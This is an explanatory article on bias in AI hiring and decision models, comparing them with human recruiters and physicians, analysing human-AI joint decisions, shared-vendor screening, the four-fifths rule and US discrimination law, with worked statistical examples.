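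Text and image models can err in opposite directions on the same job. About 85% of US engineers are men. The Stable Diffusion versions drew engineers as men 96% to 97% of the time, while 22% of the engineers in Gemini's written profiles were men.

### When people write the same stories

Population figures can't show whether a model is more biased than a person, and researchers in this area have almost never given people the same task as the model. Zack and colleagues compared GPT-4 with doctors on decisions about a given patient, but didn't have doctors invent patients. GPT-4 rated a heart stress test as highly important for 71% of men and 58% of women with identical symptoms, while cardiologists in an earlier study had shown no significant gender gap on that test. The cardiologists did favour men for angiography, a more invasive test, and GPT-4 tended to do the same.

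The best recent comparison uses stories about talking animals, for which no population figures exist. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, continue a line in which an animal says it must go somewhere. In an earlier survey, 1,327 people had continued nearly the same line, but the destination was always a river. The researchers counted the pronouns used for the animal.

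| River stories | She | He | "It", "they" or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |
| Six models | 2.8% | 31.6% | 65.6% |

Both people and models favoured male animals, the models more strongly. Of the animals given a gender, 25% of people's were female, compared with 8% of the models'. The models avoided gender more often, and Finkley and colleagues suspect this is a safeguard against bias, but the genderless characters mostly replaced female ones. The people were readers of a data-journalism site who chose to take part, so they may not represent the public.

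Older comparisons also found that people and models were biased in the same direction. Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz (2024), in *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset*, collected stories by Reddit users and by GPT-3.5 on the same 97,219 prompts. Both the users and the model described female protagonists as less powerful than male ones and focused more on their looks. The researchers call the biases similar, but the average gap between male and female protagonists was slightly larger for GPT-3.5 on all six traits they measured. For appearance, it was 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.14 for people. Human stories also varied more, as one would expect when thousands of writers are compared with one model.

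Models can also use stereotypes more often than people do, but less hostile ones. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) compared self-descriptions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with those of Americans who had described themselves, or imagined themselves as Black or White. The models used more words from lists of racial stereotypes, but only ones that sound positive or neutral, such as "tall" and "athletic". People used a wider range, including insulting ones. Whether the models or the people were more biased depends on whether bias is measured by the number of stereotypes or by their harm.

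In *Experimental Narratives* (2023), people's stories had more racially diverse characters than GPT's, but the researchers had asked the people to state each character's race, which may explain the difference.

None of the image studies gave people a comparable task. Search-engine pictures are a poor substitute because they reflect who has a photograph online and how the search engine ranks it. A direct test could ask several hundred people each to describe one engineer for an illustrator, and give several image generators the same request, with no mention of gender in it. If some of the people also described many engineers on separate occasions, the test would show whether a generator's pictures vary less than one person's choices or only less than a crowd's.

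## What happens to bias when people decide with a model's advice

Most organisations that use a model to assess people still leave the decision to a person. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. Testing people and models separately can't show how biased these joint decisions are, because the bias also depends on how much weight the person gives the advice, whether they accept some kinds of advice more readily than others, and whether they see every applicant or only those the model let through.

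In experiments, biased advice has mostly pulled people towards the model's bias. The best evidence that human review can help comes from a Danish job portal, where recruiters reduced a model's gender gap but didn't remove it.

### The arithmetic of a joint decision

Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses between a Black and a White applicant who are equally qualified. Based on the hiring studies above, say that the recruiter alone picks the Black applicant 47 times in 100, and that a model recommends the Black applicant 52 times in 100. If the recruiter follows the model in a random share *w* of cases and decides alone in the rest, the number of times in 100 that the Black applicant wins is

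*w* × 52 + (1 − *w*) × 47.

This is a weighted average, so it always lies between the two starting figures. If the recruiter follows the model 60% of the time, the biases cancel and the Black applicant wins exactly half the time.

The average no longer applies if the recruiter accepts only advice that suits their existing view. Suppose the recruiter follows half of the model's recommendations for White applicants and none of those for Black applicants. The model recommends the White applicant 48 times in 100, so the recruiter follows it 24 times. In the other 76 cases, the recruiter decides alone and picks the Black applicant 47% of the time, or about 36 times.

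| How the recruiter uses the advice | Times in 100 that the Black applicant wins |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 47 |
| Follows all of it | 52 |
| Follows a random half | 49.5 |
| Follows half the recommendations for White applicants and none for Black applicants | 36 |
| Follows half the recommendations for Black applicants and none for White applicants | 61 |

A model that slightly favours Black applicants can make a recruiter who slightly favours White applicants much more biased. This assumes that the recruiter's own choices are unrelated to the model's. If they tend to agree, the effect is smaller.

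When a model screens applicants and a person chooses among those left, the two selection rates multiply. Suppose the model passes 25% of White applicants and 23% of equally qualified Black applicants, and the recruiter then picks the same percentages of those who remain. In the end, 6.25% of White applicants and 5.29% of Black applicants succeed. A Black applicant's chance is 8% lower at each stage but 15% lower overall. On the log scale, the two biases simply add up:

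ln(0.92) + ln(0.92) ≈ −0.083 − 0.083 ≈ −0.17.

In percentage points, however, the final gap in favour of White applicants is about 1, compared with 2 at each stage, because so few applicants of either race pass both stages.

Screening also changes which applicants a recruiter can choose from. If a model applies a higher threshold to Black applicants, those who pass will tend to be stronger than the white applicants who pass, and a fair recruiter will pick a larger share of them. That narrows the gap but doesn't help the applicants the model wrongly rejected, because the recruiter never sees them.

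### Simulated advice that favours one race

Wilson and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether people adopt a model's racial bias. They recruited 528 people in the US through an online panel and had them choose candidates for 16 occupations, eight well paid (such as nurse practitioner) and eight low paid (such as housekeeper).

In each round, participants had four minutes to pick three of five male candidates for an interview. Two candidates were White, two came from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and one was clearly unqualified. Separate raters had judged the other four candidates' work histories to be similarly good. Names and memberships signalled race. Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other, so the researchers counted how often those two were White.

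The researchers simulated the advice to control its bias. Each participant did one round without advice, then one round each with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice, in random order. Severely biased advice recommended only the two candidates from one group. For the moderate bias, the researchers measured how often three text-matching models preferred White candidates, then used either those rates or the same rates with the groups swapped. After exclusions, they analysed 1,526 rounds.

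| Advice | Advice favoured White candidates (well-paid / low-paid jobs) | People picked mostly White candidates, well-paid jobs | People picked mostly White candidates, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% / 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 74% / 77% | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favours other candidates | 26% / 24% | 25% | 23% |
| Recommends only White candidates | 100% / 100% | 90% | 85% |
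| Recommends only other candidates | 0% / 0% | 9% | 14% |

Participants' choices matched the moderately biased advice almost exactly, and its weight in the weighted average was close to 1 in most conditions. For severely biased advice about well-paid jobs, the weight was about 0.8, whichever group the advice favoured. Participants as a whole therefore accepted advice even when it didn't fit a stereotype.

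In the University of Washington's account of the study, Wilson says that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". But obvious bias made people only a little less likely to follow the advice, and they still followed the most blatantly biased advice most of the time.

Distrusting the advice only partly protected participants from its bias. Those who later called the advice unimportant changed their choices by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that stereotyped advice is easier to recognise as biased. This analysis was exploratory, and participants rated the advice only after making their choices, so the ratings may partly be attempts to explain those choices.

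Half the participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and half took it afterwards. The test measured how readily they linked racial groups with high or low status. Those who took it first chose Black and Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs about 13% more often. The university describes this as a 13% drop in bias and suggests that employers could use such tests in training.

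The evidence for that is weak. The order of the tasks affected choices differently in well-paid and low-paid jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The pattern also concerns which jobs people picked candidates for, not how closely they followed the advice. The test may have made choices less stereotyped in general without making people better at resisting a biased model. Participants' scores on the test didn't help predict their choices.

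The experiment probably overstates how much bias today's chatbots would pass on. Its "moderate" advice favoured White candidates about 75% of the time, whereas the recent models that Wang and colleagues tested chose Black candidates about 52% of the time. The four qualified candidates were also about equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the advice to break a tie. A recruiter with a clear favourite would have more reason to ignore the advice.

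The finding that people were unbiased without advice is also imprecise. In low-paid jobs, participants picked mostly White candidates 41% of the time without advice and 54% with neutral advice, and even that 13-point difference wasn't statistically significant. The experiment therefore had little chance of detecting a human bias as small as the 2.1-point gap among large US employers.

### Professionals who know the tool is biased

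Experienced staff might resist biased advice better, especially if someone warns them about the bias. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the people they chose had done well.

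About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third had a "fair" tool that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a tool that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers told participants which tool they had and warned that relying on the biased one could lead them to discriminate. Both tools were random forests, a fairly simple kind of statistical model, not generative models.

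The professionals relied on the tools much less than Wilson and colleagues' participants relied on theirs. Even when a tool clearly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%. But the warning didn't make them follow the biased tool any less than the fair one.

Without a tool, the professionals favoured women. With the fair tool, this preference disappeared, and with the biased tool, they favoured men. Even a small weight on a model's advice can shift decisions if the model is strongly biased. If the recruiter in the earlier example followed a model in one case out of ten, and that model recommended the Black applicant only 10 times in 100, the recruiter would choose the Black applicant about 43 times in 100 instead of 47.

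Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that the professionals overrode the fair tool to suit their own preferences, and followed the biased tool more often when its advice matched those preferences. Their data support only part of this. Participants' stated preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices about equally with the fair tool, the biased tool and no tool. If people had mostly accepted advice they already agreed with, those preferences should have mattered more when a biased tool's advice matched them. It seems more likely that the advice shifted everyone's choices by a similar amount without changing their own biases.

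EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this conclusion, at least for a strongly biased tool. It doesn't show how much weight professionals would give a chatbot's advice, since a chatbot can also generate fluent arguments for its recommendations.

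### Physicians and the same chest-pain case

Advice can also improve decisions without changing the difference between groups. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 50 US physicians watched a video of an actor describing chest pain. Half saw a White man and half saw a Black woman, both using the same script.

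The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about urgency, risk and treatment. After each answer, they consulted the 2023 version of GPT-4 and could change their answer. For two questions everyone read the same prepared response, and for the other two they could ask GPT-4 whatever they liked.

| Correct answers | White man | Black woman | Difference, favouring the Black woman |
|---|---|---|---|
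| Before advice | 47% | 63% | 16 points |
| After advice | 65% | 80% | 15 points |

The advice raised both groups of physicians' scores by about 18 points, so the initial difference hardly changed. This is slightly surprising, because good advice should help most where there are the most errors to correct. If both groups had closed 40% of the gap to a perfect score, for example, the difference between them would have shrunk to about 10 points. Instead, the physicians who saw the White man closed about a third of the gap, and those who saw the Black woman closed nearly half.

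With 25 physicians in each group, that contrast could easily be chance. Suppose that individual improvements had a standard deviation of 0.8 questions, which is plausible for an average improvement of 0.7. The standard error of the difference between the two groups' improvements would be

0.8 × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 0.23 questions.

On that assumption, the 95% interval would extend about 0.45 questions, or 11 percentage points, in each direction, so the advice could have widened or narrowed the gap by 10 points without the trial detecting it.

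The trial used only one case, a patient with chest pain, and physicians may still treat Black women worse for other problems, such as a broken leg. Race and gender also changed together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The physicians did better with the Black woman, whereas an earlier study using the same videos had found bias in the other direction. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching.

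GPT-4's suggestions also stayed much the same when the researchers varied the patient's stated race or gender. The trial therefore tested what happens when physicians who may be biased receive roughly even-handed advice, and it provides little evidence about the effects of biased advice. In this one case, GPT-4 made physicians more accurate, with no sign that it made them more biased. Goh and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions about bias from the trial.

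### Averaging the answers of people and models

An organisation could also collect judgments from people and models separately and combine them by formula. Abels and Lenaerts (2025) did this in *Wisdom from Diversity*, using a task in which people had judged whether news headlines were real. Half the headlines were real. In the other half, researchers had swapped the group named, for example by changing "men" to "women" in a headline about who felt better off.

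Eighteen models, none of them current, did the same task as the people, rating how likely each headline was to be real from 0 (very unlikely) to 1 (very likely). One measure of racial bias was how much more readily they believed good news about White people than good news about Black people. This measures bias in belief, not in how anyone treats an applicant or patient.

The table shows results for genuine headlines about race, using groups of eight. Accuracy covers all the headlines, including those about gender and age.

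| Group and method | Bias, favouring White people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People, simple average | 0.17 | 61% |
| Models, simple average | 0.24 | 65% |
| People and models, simple average | 0.21 | 64% |
| People, learned weights | 0.08 | 75% |
| Models, learned weights | 0.14 | 70% |
| People and models, learned weights | 0.05 | 78% |

With simple averaging, the mixed groups' bias falls midway between people's and models'. Both were biased in the same direction, so mixing them couldn't cancel the bias. The models were also more accurate than people but more biased on this measure, so an employer or hospital shouldn't assume that the more accurate adviser is the fairer one.

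Abels and Lenaerts got much better results with a method that learned how much weight to give each group member on each type of headline. It favored accurate members and those whose errors offset other members' errors. Most of the improvement came from the weighting, since groups of people alone also reached a low bias with this method, but groups that combined people and models did best.

Mixed groups have an advantage because models tend to make the same mistakes as one another. Abels and Lenaerts measured this by comparing two raters, A and B, across all the headlines:

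Q = (both right × both wrong − only A right × only B right) / (both right × both wrong + only A right × only B right).

Q is 0 when two raters' errors are unrelated and 1 when one rater never misjudges a headline that the other gets right. It averaged 0.86 between models and 0.39 between people. Consulting a second model is therefore less useful than it sounds, because it will often repeat the first model's error.

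This approach is hard to use in hiring. The researchers calculated the weights from headlines they knew to be true or false, but an employer rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed. The participants also never saw the models' answers, so the study tests a formula for combining judgments rather than how people respond to advice.

### When a model chooses the shortlist

In practice, recruiters often start with a list of candidates from a model. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, a matching model has given them an initial list of 100 candidates, whom they can consider or skip. Recruiters cannot see the candidates' names, photos or gender.

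In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. They divided women's selection rate by men's, so a ratio below 1 means men were selected at a higher rate.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate over men's |
|---|---|
| Model alone, top of its list | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list, picks from it | 0.79 |
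| Recruiters who used the list, all their picks | 0.85 |

Recruiters who used the list and then searched for more candidates came closest to equal rates, at 0.85. A weighted average of 0.70 and 0.81 could not be that high, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that looking at the recommendations improved the recruiters' own searches.

However, recruiters decided when to use the list, and they may have used it for different kinds of jobs. The model's top picks had a ratio of 0.71 in the vacancies where recruiters used the list, which implies about 0.68 in the others. That difference of 0.03 has nothing to do with the recruiters, and it is almost as large as the 0.04 difference between recruiters who used the list and those who skipped it. Much of the apparent benefit of combining people and models may therefore come from differences between the jobs.

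A comparison within the same vacancies is more reliable. In those vacancies, the ratio rose from 0.71 among the model's top picks to 0.79 among the candidates recruiters chose from its list, so human review removed a little over a quarter of the gap in favour of men. Recruiters could also look beyond the list, and the candidates they found that way had a more balanced ratio of 0.88.

These ratios measure outcomes, not direct discrimination, so they also depend on which jobs employers advertised and who was qualified for them. Even so, this is the best evidence here that human review can reduce a model's gender gap in real recruitment.

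A model's shortlist can also include more women than a recruiter's. For *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), Avery, Ip and colleagues advertised technology jobs in the US and received over 3,000 applications. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool scored the same interviews. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on shortlists based on the tool's scores than on those based on the recruiters' scores, and the share of underrepresented minorities, mostly Black and Hispanic applicants, was over 7 points higher. The tool's scores also predicted applicants' careers a year later at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores did.

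Recruiters who had to choose from the tool's shortlist would therefore start with a more diverse group. But the recruiters in the experiment never saw the tool's scores, so the results don't show whom they would have picked from that shortlist. The gap between the shortlists, like the Jobindex ratios, doesn't measure direct discrimination.

The interview format could also cause an employer to lose some women before the tool scores them. Many applicants dropped out when they had to record answers without an interviewer, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete such an interview.

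### Summaries and interviews by a model

Even when a person makes every decision, a model may determine what that person knows about the applicant. In the experiment by Bohren and colleagues, hiring managers showed almost no direct bias but offered men more because a model had written better recommendation letters for men. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar problem in résumé summaries.

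The researchers had four older models, including GPT-4o-mini, write nearly a million summaries of the same résumés under names that signalled eight combinations of race and gender. In each summary, three sentences stated facts and a fourth assessed how well the applicant suited the job. The facts hardly changed with the name. The assessment usually didn't either, but it occasionally changed a lot, with no group consistently better off. In one case, a model credited an applicant with "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name but "staff management" under a Black man's.

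Nghiem and colleagues then had two models score the applicants from 1 to 10 and counted how often swapping the name moved an applicant across a pass mark of 6. The table shows the results for summaries written by Gemma, an open model from Google.

| What the judging model read | Result changed, GPT-4o-mini judging | Result changed, Gemma judging |
|---|---|---|
| Original résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Assessment sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
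| Full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Scores based only on the assessment were clearly less stable than those based on the résumé, but scores based on the full summary were not consistently so. Much of the instability had little to do with names. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name changed the assessment sharply, rerunning the model with the same name also changed it sharply. The summaries therefore seem to add more noise than bias. Because the judges were models, it is unknown how much recruiters would react to such differences in wording.

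Models now conduct interviews as well. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that received about 70,000 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. Some applicants spoke to a human recruiter, some to a voice agent built on a language model, and some could choose. Recruiters made every hiring decision. The main comparison between human and AI interviewers covers 53,660 applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026).

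Among applicants assigned to the voice agent, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a person. Applicants assigned to the voice agent were also 17% more likely to get the job and still have it after a month. In a 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the workers hired this way were no less productive.

The main gender result comes from a survey of applicants, in which 3.30% of those with an AI interviewer reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those with a human interviewer (*p* = 0.02). Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* presents this as a sign that the AI interviewers avoided some of the biases that other studies have found in AI. The result is encouraging, but the survey measured whether applicants felt discriminated against, not whether equally able women and men received offers at equal rates. The difference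 could also be due to chance, because the survey asked about stress, comfort and several other things.

The experiment also shows that a model can change how people decide without recommending anyone. When the voice agent did the interview, recruiters put less weight on it and more on a language test. This could reduce bias if recruiters' impressions of interviews are more biased than the test, or increase it if the test disadvantages some group.

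### Whether human review corrects a model's bias

Human review can reduce a model's bias, but not reliably. At Jobindex, recruiters narrowed a model's gender gap when they could take their time and search beyond its list. In the experiments by Wilson and colleagues and by the Joint Research Centre, people's decisions moved towards biased advice, even when the bias was blatant or the researchers had warned them. EU law nevertheless relies partly on human oversight to prevent discrimination.

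Reviewers also face a statistical problem that neither training nor goodwill can solve, because a small bias is invisible in individual decisions. Suppose a model prefers the Black applicant in 52 of every 100 pairs of equally qualified applicants. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a reviewer would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.02² = 4,900 pairs.

At 20 pairs a week, that would take a reviewer nearly five years, even if they remembered every pair and could tell which applicants were equally qualified. If a model favoured one group three times out of four, the bias would become noticeable after about 30 pairs, but each participant in Wilson and colleagues' study saw only one round of such advice.

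An organisation can detect small biases much faster by pooling the model's recommendations across all its reviewers, or by running thousands of matched applications through the model before using it. It should also count the final decisions, because reviewers who accept some kinds of advice more readily than others can create a large gap between groups even when the gap in the model's recommendations is small.

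## Whether a model that is less biased than people is good enough

An organisation that has measured a model's bias still has to decide how much of it to accept. One standard is that the model should be less biased than the people it replaces. Another is that it should treat equally qualified applicants the same, however biased people are. The choice of standard matters most for recent models, which often have a small bias in the opposite direction to employers'.

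If the only alternative is to keep human decision-makers, a model's lower bias is a good reason to switch to it. But lower bias does little to justify leaving a known bias uncorrected, and it is not a defence under any of the laws described below.

### The case for each standard

Someone has to choose among the applicants, so an employer that rejects a model usually keeps using recruiters. In the audit by Kline and colleagues, the gap of 2.1 percentage points among large US employers comes to 210 lost contacts for every 10,000 Black applicants. A model with a third of that gap would reduce the number to 70. If an employer rejected the model because it was still biased, another 140 of those applicants would not get a reply.

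This argument works only if the alternative to the model is recruiters. Discrimination was concentrated in some firms, so a firm with fair recruiters could do worse with a model that is less biased than the average recruiter. The alternative might also be a different model, or the same one after more work. If a few weeks of testing could cut the figure from 70 to 10, the recruiters' figure of 210 is no reason to stop at 70.

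The case for equal treatment starts with the individual applicant. A woman who loses an interview because of her sex has a complaint against the employer, even if a recruiter would have rejected more women. The recruiter might not have rejected her. Switching from people to a model changes who loses as well as how many lose, so the 140 applicants in the example are a net figure, and some other applicants may lose interviews only because of the switch.

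Equal treatment is hard to apply as a standard because every test has a margin of error, so nobody can show that a bias is exactly zero. In practice, someone has to choose a limit on how much bias to accept, like the margins in Vohra and Ravikiran's equivalence tests.

Comparing a model's bias with people's helps an employer decide whether to switch to the model, but checking whether it treats people equally regardless of race or gender is a better way to tell if it still needs correcting.

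### A model that slightly favours Black or female applicants

The models that Wang and colleagues tested chose the Black candidate about 52 times in 100 when both candidates were equally qualified. The comparable figure was about 47 for the large US employers and about 40 for the employers in the pooled international studies. The models were therefore much less biased than the pooled employers, but only slightly less biased than the large US ones.

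The same models do worse on gender. They chose the woman about 53 times in 100, while employers on average treat men and women almost equally. A typical large firm, which favours one sex by about two percentage points, would also pick that sex about 53 times in 100. A model can therefore be less biased than people on race and more biased on gender, even though both preferences are small.

The models fail the equal-treatment standard on both race and gender. A White man whom a model turns down for an interview because of his race or gender has the same complaint as a Black woman whom a recruiter turns down because of hers.

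One could defend the models' preference as compensation, because a Black applicant who applied to equal numbers of jobs screened by models and by people would win about half the time overall (52% and 47% average to 49.5%). But nobody chose the size of this compensation or who receives it, and the White applicants who lose may not be the ones who gained elsewhere. Black applicants can't count on it either, since the same model may penalise those who write in African American English.

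US law has allowed some deberate programmes to correct past discrimination, but employers who run them now have less protection. In mid-2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, withdrew its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains that employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on those guidelines in good faith. An employer whose model happened to favour Black applicants would be in an even weaker position, because it would have no affirmative action plan to cite.

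### Models are easier to examine than recruiters

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect and correct. Mullainathan had run the Boston and Chicago audit with Bertrand, so he knew how hard discrimination is to detect in people.

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that discrimination can be easier to detect and correct in an algorithm than in a recruiter. A recruiter who rejects someone because of race may hide the reason or not know it, and has usually made too few comparable decisions for a pattern to show. People who build an algorithm must choose explicitly which outcome to predict, which information to use and which past cases to learn from. If they keep records, an investigator can examine each choice. An investigator can also change an applicant's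 race, run the algorithm again and see whether the answer changes. Once the cause is known, changing software is easier than changing the habits of thousands of recruiters. They made their argument conditional on regulation, because it works only if someone keeps the records and lets investigators see them.

They were writing about algorithms that learn to predict one outcome from a chosen set of data. The first part of the argument applies poorly to language models, because an employer that uses one did not choose its training text, and most developers don't release that text. The second part applies very well to them, since an investigator can swap the names on thousands of applications and compare a model's answers, as Gao and colleagues did.

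Attempts to reduce bias in models have had mixed results. Karvonen and Marks removed most of the racial and gender gaps they found by editing the models' activations, but this requires access to a model's internals, which customers of commercial models don't have. When Kondapally and colleagues trained a model to treat two dialects alike, the gap between the dialects shrank on some traits and grew on others.

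### Getting data from systems in use

Anyone can test a public model, but applicants face a particular employer's version of it, with its own instructions, job descriptions and cutoff. These details matter because adding a company description to the prompt was enough to create a racial gap in Karvonen and Marks's tests. An outsider would need the employer's or vendor's cooperation to test that version.

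Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) had that cooperation for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They obtained 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, had screened them all.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each role, pymetrics trained a classifier, not a generative model, to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. The classifier then gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5.

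The study shows how useful such access can be. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models, including models for jobs those applicants had never applied for. Each of the 939 received at least 52 recommendations. Researchers could not practically ask 495 recruiters to reassess 939 people, so this is the kind of examination Kleinberg and colleagues had in mind.

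The study also shows how fragile such access is. The vendor volunteered the data under an agreement that gave it no veto over the findings, and the access ended in December 2025. About 60% of applicants had not reported their race. The researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were and didn't know how employers used the recommendations. They worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access, as the EU does for the largest online platforms.

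US policy is moving in the opposite direction. On 8 December 2026, the EEOC voted to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Those reports cover workers, not applicants, so the agency could never have used them to tell whether a particular model was biased, but they helped it decide where to look.

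### One model at many employers

A small bias can do more harm in one widely used model than in many separate recruiters. Kline and colleagues found that employers replied to 25.1% of White applicants and 23.0% of equally qualified Black applicants. Suppose people with these chances of a reply each apply for 20 jobs. The table compares 20 employers who decide independently with 20 who all rely on the same decision by one model.

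| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of replies, either way | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Chance of no reply, independent employers | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Chance of no reply, one shared decision | 74.9% | 77.0% |

Applicants get the same number of replies on average whether employers decide independently or share one decision, so an audit of callback gaps would show no difference between the two cases. When employers decide independently, nearly every applicant hears from at least one, and bias leaves about 0.2 more Black applicants per hundred with no reply at all. That figure rises to about 2 per hundred when employers share a decision, and applying elsewhere doesn't help those applicants.

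*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) describes such a model as a bottleneck, a point that people must pass through to reach many opportunities. The paper also notes that a single firm can't detect the problem because it can't see its competitors' rejections.

Real models fall between the two extremes in the table. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of applicants who applied for four positions received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. The average rejection rate was 41.8%. If every position had rejected applicants independently at that rate, the figures would have been about 3% (0.418⁴) and 0.02% (0.418¹⁰). One reason for the difference is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against them many times.

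For comparison, the researchers checked Kline and colleagues' data and found no more repeated rejection than independent decisions would produce. They suggest that the excess may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues invented their applicants and made them about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, and recruiters working separately would tend to reject the same weak ones. Some of the repeated rejection at pymetrics would probably have happened without a shared vendor. To find out how much, researchers would need many recruiters to assess the same real applicants separately.

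It is also unclear how far the result applies to language models. They often answer the same request differently, and employers give them different instructions, so an applicant rejected once might well pass the next time. But Abels and Lenaerts found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, so variety among vendors may offer less protection than it seems to.

### The four-fifths rule at work

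Bommasani and colleagues also checked for adverse impact using the four-fifths rule, which comes from guidelines that US agencies issued in 1978. An investigator divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group and looks for a ratio below 0.8 that chance is unlikely to explain.

The result can depend on how the investigator groups the jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary of their own work, illustrates this with a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs but not for finance jobs. The table adds invented numbers to this example.

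| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Lower rate over higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 300 of 500 (60%) | 210 of 500 (42%) | 0.70 |
| Warehouse | 250 of 500 (50%) | 290 of 500 (58%) | 0.86 |
| Both together | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 0.91 |

The finance job fails the rule. To check whether chance could explain the gap, the investigator divides it by its standard error, using the overall selection rate of 51%:

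(0.42 − 0.60) / √(0.51 × 0.49 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ −5.7.

A value below −1.96 is statistically significant, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the two jobs pass when their results are combined, because including the warehouse job makes the finance job's gap harder to see.

The same thing happened in the real data. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when the researchers tested each position separately and corrected for the number of tests, 10.6% of positions had adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants, compared with 0.5% against White applicants. Those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications and 15% of Asian applicants' applications.

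These percentages are shares of applications, although the Stanford summary describes them as shares of applicants. They count every application to an affected position, including the successful ones. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward, or about 7% of all applications from Black applicants.

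The study doesn't show bias in the narrow sense either, because the applicants differed in how they played the games. No recruiters assessed the same people, so the study also can't show whether the employers would have had smaller or larger gaps without pymetrics.

The four-fifths rule is also a poor test for the small biases in most hiring experiments. The large US employers had a ratio of 23.0 / 25.1 ≈ 0.92, against Black applicants. The models tested by Wang and colleagues had a ratio of 48 / 52 ≈ 0.92, against White applicants. Both are well above the rule's threshold of 0.8, while the Boston and Chicago employers, at 0.67, would have failed.

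### US law and its enforcement

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both ways a hiring model might discriminate. Disparate treatment means treating an individual worse because of race or sex, however small the difference. Title VII also protects White people and men, and the Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio* (2025) that members of majority groups don't need more proof than other plaintiffs.

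A test that changes only the applicant's name comes close to showing that race caused any difference in the results. But a disparate-treatment claim normally also requires intent, and the law is unsettled on whether an employer intends a preference that its model learned in training. An employer that found the preference in an audit and kept using the model would have a harder time denying intent. This gives employers an unfortunate reason not to test their models.

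Disparate impact covers practices that look neutral but exclude one group more than others, and it doesn't require proof of intent. A claim has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes the disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

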